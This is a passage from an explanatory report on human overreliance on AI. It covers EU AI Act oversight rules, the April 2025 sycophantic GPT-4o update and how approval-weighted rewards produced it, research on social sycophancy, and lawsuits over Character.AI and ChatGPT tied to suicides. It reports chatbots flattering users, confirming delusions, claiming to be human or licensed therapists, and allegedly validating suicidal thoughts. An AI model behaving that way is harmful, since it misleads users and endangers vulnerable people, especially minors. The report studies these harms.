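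Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The listed uses include facial recognition searches by police and AI that helps judges research the law, but not a lawyer's use of a general chatbot, so Article 14 would not have covered Schwartz.

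Legal scholars doubt that awareness is enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act puts too much responsibility on suppliers, because automation bias also depends on conditions controlled by the organisation using the system, such as how much time people have. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the requirement will be hard to enforce, and question whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, so the policies can make flawed systems seem safe and shift blame to their operators.

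Experiments mostly support these doubts. Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after learning about automation bias, and the doctors in Qazi's trial made mistakes despite 20 hours of training. Awareness may help a little, but a detective can't use it to determine whether a particular match is wrong.

The Act has stricter rules for facial recognition. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone. At least two competent people must also verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law exempts the police from this requirement. Two officers who only compare the faces could both mistake a lookalike for the offender. The verification rule will protect people like Lipps only if officers also check evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as where the person was at the time of the crime.

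## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Before ChatGPT invented any cases for Schwartz, it argued his client's side because he had asked it to. A chatbot can mislead people by agreeing with what they already believe, even when it invents nothing. This is a form of sycophancy, which also includes flattery. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered people so noticeably that the company withdrew it within days.

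### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

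OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which had led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and "emotional over-reliance".

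According to the second account, OpenAI trains the model by having it write replies to a prompt, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the model's memory of users and its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

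OpenAI's test results before the release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes research from 2023 in which larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of the favourable test results. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when other results look good.

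### How approval can reward flattery

A change in the reward signals can produce flattery that nobody intended. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. The chatbot could give a candid reply that explains the flaws or a flattering one that praises the plan. One signal scores the quality of each reply, and another scores how much the user approves of it. If approval has weight *w*, the total reward is (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval.

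| Reply | Quality | Approval | Total reward, *w* = 0.1 | Total reward, *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Training favours the candid reply when the weight on approval, *w*, is 0.1 and the flattering reply when it is 0.5, although neither reply has changed and the quality signal still rates the candid one higher. Both replies score 0.7 when *w* is one third, and above that the flattering reply scores higher.

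An A/B test might not reveal the mistake. OpenAI's tests measured thumbs-up rates, users' preferences between replies, and how much people used the model. The flattering reply in the example would have done better in such a test, because users approve of it more. But removing approval from training altogether would lose useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### When the user supplies the belief

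The doctors and lawyers who overrelied on AI accepted errors that the AI had introduced, but in a sycophantic conversation the user often supplies the belief and the chatbot agrees with it. If a user suspects a colleague of plotting against them, for example, the chatbot may reply sympathetically without making any false statement that the user could look up. Its only information about the colleague comes from the user, so its agreement adds no evidence.

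*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" disagrees with them but still tells them what they may want to hear.

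Measures of overreliance that count how often users switch their answers can miss overreliance on a sycophantic model, because the model agrees with the user from the start. The user has no reason to switch, but may become more certain of their answer and act on it.

### Experiments on personal advice

Cheng and colleagues therefore measured how sure people were that they were right and how willing they were to repair a quarrel. The researchers reported two experiments in a preprint and added a third in a longer version published in *Science* in March 2026.

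They first tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. On average, the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher, and The Decoder reports that the gap ranged from 38 to 55 points. These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. The median model gave 885 such replies, so most of its replies took no clear side.

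The models also answered 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where Reddit users had blamed the poster, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This result alone doesn't prove bias towards the user, because a model that was merely bad at judging quarrels would also side with some of these posters. The models also responded to 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent a document, and endorsed the act in 47% of replies that took a side.

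In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot to be either critical or about as sycophantic as commercial models. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the difference in average answers between people who received affirmation and those who received criticism.

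| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants' letters to the other person showed a similar effect. Of the letters from people who had received affirmation, 50% contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 75% of the letters from those who had received criticism.

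People also preferred the flattery. They rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Many described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but didn't significantly reduce its influence, another sign that people can trust AI less without relying on it less. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations.

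The experiments compared affirmation with criticism and had no group that received neither, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often read it as approval. In the live-chat experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so the results show that sycophancy influenced people's judgement, but not that it made their judgement worse.

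*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without AI, and its results were more reassuring. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning.

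Despite this one-sided advice, the chatbot brought the decisions of people leaning opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would drive them apart. A chatbot told to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but still didn't drive them apart compared with having no chat. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, so people may like flattery only up to a point.

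Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the information in the reply. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. This explanation is less reassuring for quarrels, because a chatbot can give an investor new information about risk, but its only information about an absent friend is what the user has written. It could still bring up how the friend might see things, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies were less likely to address the other person's perspective.

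### Users who gave up their own judgement

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for harm in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. They searched for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, and for users who handed over their moral judgements or important personal decisions. They mostly measured the potential for these harms, because they could rarely tell from a transcript what a user did afterwards.

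Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

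Sycophantic validation was the most common cause of moderate or severe risk of false beliefs, while outright fabrication was rare. In some conversations, users described elaborate plots against them and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users typically sought this validation and built on it, so most of these conversations escalated.

In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed contrary to their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and regretted it. One wrote, "It wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret something later may never tell the chatbot.

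Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which a user had adopted a false belief. The share was lower only when people had acted against their values, which they often regretted. Training on such ratings could therefore reward harmful conversations if users don't recognise the harm before rating them. But the ratings don't show whether the same users would have liked a more candid reply less.

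Companies usually train models with a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer, instead of using raw ratings alone. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers, selecting the replies it scored highest didn't make harmful ones much more or less common.

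The study covers only Claude, and its automated classifiers make mistakes. Potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was new models, different users or people's greater willingness to confide in Claude.

### Whether warmth stops people checking

A friendly manner might also make people less likely to check what a chatbot tells them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this in *The Decision to Verify* with 199 people who each answered six factual questions. A chatbot gave each person three right and three wrong answers, in either a neutral style or a warm one with emojis and enthusiastic praise for the question. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

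Warmth made no significant difference to whether people checked the chatbot's answers, which depended much more on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit them. But when the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, but narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with a chatbot in general, rather than specifically making its errors harder to notice.

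People who checked a larger number of ordinary websites also did not get more answers right, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict.

Cheng and colleagues found no significant effect of a warm style on how people judged a quarrel. But *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper that found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Yazan and colleagues could not detect this effect because they kept the content of the answers the same and changed only the style.

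### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Newer models still flatter users, but how much depends on how people access them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same prompts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both the consumer websites and the programming interfaces that developers use. Companies often add instructions to the consumer versions, which may make them warmer.

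In one test, Klem and Peters gave each model 1,000 conflicts, described once from each side, and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. This avoids the weakness of using only posts where the writer was at fault. They counted the model as sycophantic if it told both people they were not in the wrong, which a model answering at random would do 25% of the time. DeepSeek did this in 43% of conflicts through its website and 82.3% through its programming interface.

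DeepSeek's result on this test was an exception. Klem and Peters measured four forms of sycophancy, including softening criticism and accepting the user's framing, and found that the consumer versions of the models were generally more sycophantic than the versions accessed through programming interfaces. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56, enough to raise a rate of 50% to 88%. They cite a review which found that 96% of 113 earlier studies had mainly used programming interfaces, so published figures may understate how much flattery the public receives.

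Models show little sign of becoming more sycophantic over time. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the one in the experiment, and newer models were no worse than older ones. Anthropic reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but it also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A model that criticises everything doesn't help users tell a bad plan from a good one.

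### Emotional reliance and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew the April update but kept GPT-4o available, and some people became deeply attached to it. Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort, company or guidance so much that it displaces other people or one's own judgement. Unlike accepting a wrong answer, it can do damage even when each reply is harmless, because of what the person stops doing elsewhere. Sycophancy can encourage this reliance, since it is easier to spend time with someone who always agrees.

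When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model, while others preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) calls this style people-pleasing.

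OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but developers could still use it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day, though that could be about 100,000 people. Some begged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep it, and others tried to recreate it on their own computers. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

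Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise social skills, but that some users might grieve for it as they would for a friend. "They're losing their support system," she said. OpenAI responded to such users partly by letting them choose a friendlier tone and adjust the warmth of its newer models. That gives people more control, but if warmth also increases sycophancy, those who choose a warmer model may get flattery they didn't want.

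Sharma and colleagues found similar attachments to Claude. In conversations with moderate or severe signs of attachment, users most often treated the chatbot as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. In conversations where users seemed dependent on Claude, most still had some support from other people, but about a quarter had none or had rejected it. The study can't show whether dependence on the chatbot isolated these people or isolation made them dependent. Researchers need trials that follow people over time to find out.

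### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Families have sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT's validation of its users, including the deaths of teenagers who used GPT-4o. One case concerns an adult, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then died by suicide in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits that followed, one in California state court for Adams's estate and one in federal court for Soelberg's.

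The federal complaint alleges that ChatGPT assured Soelberg he was not crazy, validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, and eventually convinced him that she was trying to kill him. It also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate users. According to the complaint, Soelberg was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world that ChatGPT created and expanded. If the allegations are true, the chatbot confirmed his beliefs and added to them, as in the escalating conversations Sharma and colleagues describe.

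OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case because the state court was already considering the same events. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused, so both lawsuits could proceed. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's that way. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

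## Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

The lawsuits over Suzanne Adams's death followed an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking with the company's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), she told a US Senate subcommittee that hers was the first wrongful death lawsuit in the country against an AI company over a suicide. Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States to reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, or contact a local crisis line elsewhere.

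Sewell mostly used the chatbots to talk to fictional characters rather than to get information, and according to his mother's complaint, he fell in love with one of them.

### How Character.AI worked

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model. According to the complaint, Google declined to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left that November to start Character Technologies. They released their chatbot on the web about a year later and as a mobile app in May 2023.

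Character.AI let users message chatbots that each played a character. Users could choose an existing character, such as a celebrity, an interviewer or someone from a television series, or create one by entering a name, a description and a definition. They could keep the characters they created private or share them with everyone. They could also invent a persona for themselves, which affected how the characters responded to them.

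The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises the complaint's allegation that even the app's user-made characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. If so, the company had more control over what a character wrote than the person who had made it.

The conversations resembled those in an ordinary messaging app. Three dots appeared while a character was "typing", and characters stuttered or wrote sounds such as "Uhm". The complaint alleges that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes users talking with characters for weeks or months while the company stored every exchange.

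Teenagers could easily join. The app was free, with a premium version at $9.99 a month, and until August 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and over. Kentucky alleges in a later lawsuit that the company did not verify ages until late 2025 and relied on the birthdate each user entered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). TechSpot reports that 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million American accounts belonged to people registered as minors. If Kentucky is right about the age checks, the true number of minors could be higher.

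### What the complaint says happened

Sewell began using the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also to others, including a teacher and a supposed licensed therapist. The complaint alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left his school's junior varsity basketball team and later paid for the premium version. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters.

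Over the following months his mental health and schoolwork got worse. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and thought social media was the cause. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone, intending to keep it until the end of the school year. He died later that month, and the complaint alleges that he was in contact with a character shortly before his death. Garcia told senators that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it wasn't human or that he should talk to someone who could help. She also said the platform had no way to alert an adult.

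The complaint reproduces parts of Sewell's conversations with the characters, including sexual exchanges. There is no comparable record of why his health declined. The complaint attributes the decline to the app, but a teenager who is becoming unwell may also turn to a chatbot more, and a court would have had to consider both possibilities at trial. The public record of the conversations is also incomplete. Garcia said her lawyers had reviewed other statements that Sewell made just before his death, but that she could not see them because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

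Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case on legal grounds before answering her account of the facts. In a statement reported by the Free Speech Center, Character.AI said it cared deeply about its users' safety and aimed to provide an "engaging and safe" space.

### What the judge decided in May 2025

Judge Anne Conway ruled on the requests to dismiss in May 2025. At this stage, an American court assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. Conway therefore decided which claims could continue, but made no findings about what caused Sewell's death.

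Several of Garcia's claims rested on product liability, which in its strictest form makes a company responsible for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was not careless. The defendants replied that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Some precedent supported them. American courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and in 2002 a federal appeals court refused to do so for video games, films and internet material that had allegedly led someone to kill. But in 2022 a Florida trial court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, because the claim was that the app's design had distracted the driver.

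Conway made a similar distinction. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned content, such as sexual messages and characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned design. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She did not decide whether any of these features was a defect or caused the death.

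This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a ride-hailing app. An age check is clearly part of the design, but a character's human mannerisms appear in its text, so a stutter could count as either design or expression. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If other courts adopt this reasoning, plaintiffs may be able to present many complaints about what a chatbot wrote as complaints about how the company built it.

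Garcia also alleged that the company had failed to warn her of the app's dangers. To win, she would have had to prove that the lack of a warning caused the harm. The defendants objected that she had not shown that she monitored Sewell's use of technology or routinely read warnings. Conway knew of no rule that required this in a complaint, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known the risks. A warning to a parent differs from the disclaimers that did little to change how medical students used ChatGPT, because a parent can take the app away.

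For her negligence claim, Garcia had to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. People ordinarily have no legal duty to prevent someone else's suicide. A hospital takes on that duty when it has a patient in its custody, but Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell. Conway instead relied on a more general rule in Florida law, under which anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. The complaint alleged at length that the defendants had known the risks. Garcia would still have had to prove that they were careless and that their carelessness caused the death.

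Three other claims survived. In them, Garcia alleged that the defendants had broken a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16, had deceived users, and had profited unfairly from Sewell's subscription and personal data. Conway dismissed only Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on her. The judge found that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was directed at Sewell rather than his mother. She also allowed the founders to argue again later that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

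### Google's role

Google did not publish the app, so Garcia needed separate grounds for suing Google. She argued first that it had made a component of a defective product. A company that supplies a component can be liable if the component is defective, or if the company substantially helps to build it into a product that becomes defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had built the model behind Character.AI and had supplied computing power that the app could not have existed without.

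She also argued that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. She cited the computing services that Google had tailored to the start-up's needs and internal Google research on the dangers of its language models. Conway allowed both arguments to proceed. A Google spokesperson strongly disagreed, telling Law360 in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

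The ruling could affect other companies that supply language models. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, asks whether any company that provides a model for someone else's chatbot could now be strictly liable for harm the chatbot does. The order is somewhat narrower. Conway wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public, and that routine business services don't count as substantial help. A company that licenses its model to a customer and helps build a companion chatbot with it has more reason to worry about liability.

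Google's largest deal with Character.AI came after Sewell died, so it could not have contributed to his death. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that Google agreed in August 2024 to pay $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders.

### The free-speech defence

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, quotes Character Technologies as arguing that courts had consistently dismissed claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide.

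The defence relied on users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote, not on the chatbot having rights. Conway accepted that the company could assert this right on its users' behalf, and compared the company to a beer seller who had challenged a law against selling beer to young men.

She then considered whether the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants compared their characters to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway found that they had not explained how the two were alike. The Supreme Court had protected games because they communicate ideas, and she wanted to know whether text from a language model was expressive in the same way. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold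 that the output was speech "at this stage".

The judge left open whether chatbot output has the human intent needed for speech, but the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers helped represent Garcia, writes that she concluded it does not. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and in June 2025 it offered the court a brief supporting an early appeal (FIRE, 2025). AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong.

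The critics' point about users is reasonable, because if the law protects a reader's right to receive ideas, it isn't obvious why a human must have chosen each word. But even if the output was speech, some claims might have survived. For example, a court could still have considered whether the company should have checked users' ages.

### The settlement

The case never went to trial. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The parties did not disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according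 to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

No court has therefore decided whether Character.AI contributed to Sewell's death. Conway had assumed that the complaint's allegations were true, and no jury heard the evidence. The settlement is also weak evidence about causation. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won. A family may settle to avoid years of litigation about a child's death.

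### Juliana Peralta and a teenager in Texas

Juliana Peralta, of Thornton, Colorado, started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year, according to McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*. A lawsuit over her death followed in September 2025. Because of her case, the allegations against Character.AI don't depend on one boy's relationship with one character. She was also a year above the minimum age in the app's original rating. This makes the lack of age checks a less complete explanation, since even a perfect check would have admitted her under that rating.

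Nolan reports an allegation that a chatbot encouraged a 17-year-old in Texas to self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The case resembles Soelberg's more than Sewell's because the chatbot allegedly endorsed a grievance against a family member. It also shows that a chatbot's influence could endanger people who never use it. The teenager survived and can testify about what they believed and how the conversations affected them, which nobody can do for Sewell or Juliana.

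### State lawsuits and bankruptcy

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the filing in Garcia's case. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes this as the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. The complaint alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young people, although its chatbots manipulated minors and showed them material about sex and self-harm, and that it collected children's data without their parents' consent. It also mentions chatbots modelled on characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*.

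Kentucky wants $2,000 for each wilful violation and a court order to stop the alleged practices. Because the state's claims mainly concern marketing and data, it may be able to win without proving that a chatbot caused any particular child's death. When Bot Mutiny reviewed the case in December 2026, it found no ruling on the allegations and no answer from the company.

Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025, but its legal and financial problems continued. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced that it had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs as well as potential liabilities from litigation and dealings with regulators.

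Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that they were concerned about any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the states considered the limits on minors incomplete and feared that a buyer could reverse them, since the company had adopted them voluntarily. In December the company chose a buyer for the platform, for more than $32 million. The sale needed the court's approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December. The buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

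### Whether this was overreliance

Little in Garcia's complaint fits the usual definition of overreliance, because most of what a character writes in a role play is neither right nor wrong. When a character from a television series declares its love, for example, the user has no correct answer to check the declaration against.

Two of the complaint's allegations do concern false statements. The first is that characters insisted they were real. Garcia alleged that Sewell believed this about the character he loved because he lacked the maturity to know otherwise. Kentucky similarly accuses the company of exploiting children's "inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends'", according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). The second allegation is that some characters claimed to be licensed therapists, though Conway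 pointed out that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed them.

It is hard to know what Sewell believed about the characters. He used invented names and personas in the conversations, which suggests that he understood them at least partly as fiction, but he may also have thought he was talking to someone real. People can love a character they know to be invented, and a 14-year-old may not have a settled view of what a chatbot is. A trial might have examined the question, but the case was settled first.

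The term "emotional reliance" fits the allegations better. According to the complaint, Sewell withdrew from his family, gave up a sport and came to feel he could not be without the character. On this account, the conversations harmed him partly by taking the place of other people in his life.

The complaint cites Google employees who feared that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, because people naturally assume that words come from someone who intends them and can be held accountable for them. This mistake falls between false belief and attachment, and a user can make it without believing any particular false statement. Conway's order adopts the employees' phrase to describe how the alleged defect affected Sewell.

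A clear and repeated statement that the characters are not people could help children who think they are, but it may change little for children attached to characters they know to be artificial. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling replies as AI-written did not significantly reduce their influence, though those participants were reading advice about imagined conflicts rather than talking to a companion chatbot for months. Most of the rules Garcia asked Congress to adopt would not depend on correcting a false belief. She called for age checks, safety testing, crisis protocols and a ban on chatbots engaging children with romantic or sensual messages.

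## Adam Raine and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Sewell Setzer talked to fictional characters on an app built for that purpose. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, used ChatGPT, and at first he mostly asked it about his schoolwork. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant and caused his death, which OpenAI denies. (People in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, or contact Samaritans in the United Kingdom.)

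### From schoolwork to confidences

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* gives the family's account, drawing on chats that Adam's parents found on his devices. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemistry, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs, and later about universities, careers and California's rules for teenage drivers. According to the complaint, ChatGPT praised his curiosity and kept offering to continue the conversation.

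Late that autumn, Raine began writing to ChatGPT about loneliness and anxiety. His dog and his grandmother had recently died, and he said he felt nothing about it. ChatGPT said that numbness after a loss can be the brain's way of protecting itself, and offered to talk more. When he asked which philosophy matched his view that life was meaningless, it named absurdism and existential nihilism and asked what still mattered to him. He said he lived for his family.

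Taken alone, many of these replies look harmless or even kind. According to the complaint, ChatGPT kept exploring Adam's feelings when it should have suggested a mental health professional, and so acted as a therapist. Matthew Raine told Congress in September 2025 that ChatGPT had gone from a "homework helper" to a confidant and then a "suicide coach" (Fortune, 2025).

Ordinary reliance can become emotional reliance in this way. A student who gets useful answers about chemistry has some reason to trust the chatbot on that subject, but no evidence of how well it responds to despair. Lee and See warned that people may trust the whole system anyway.

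In December Adam told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated them and, over the following months, gave him detailed information that helped him plan his death, sometimes along with details of where to get help.

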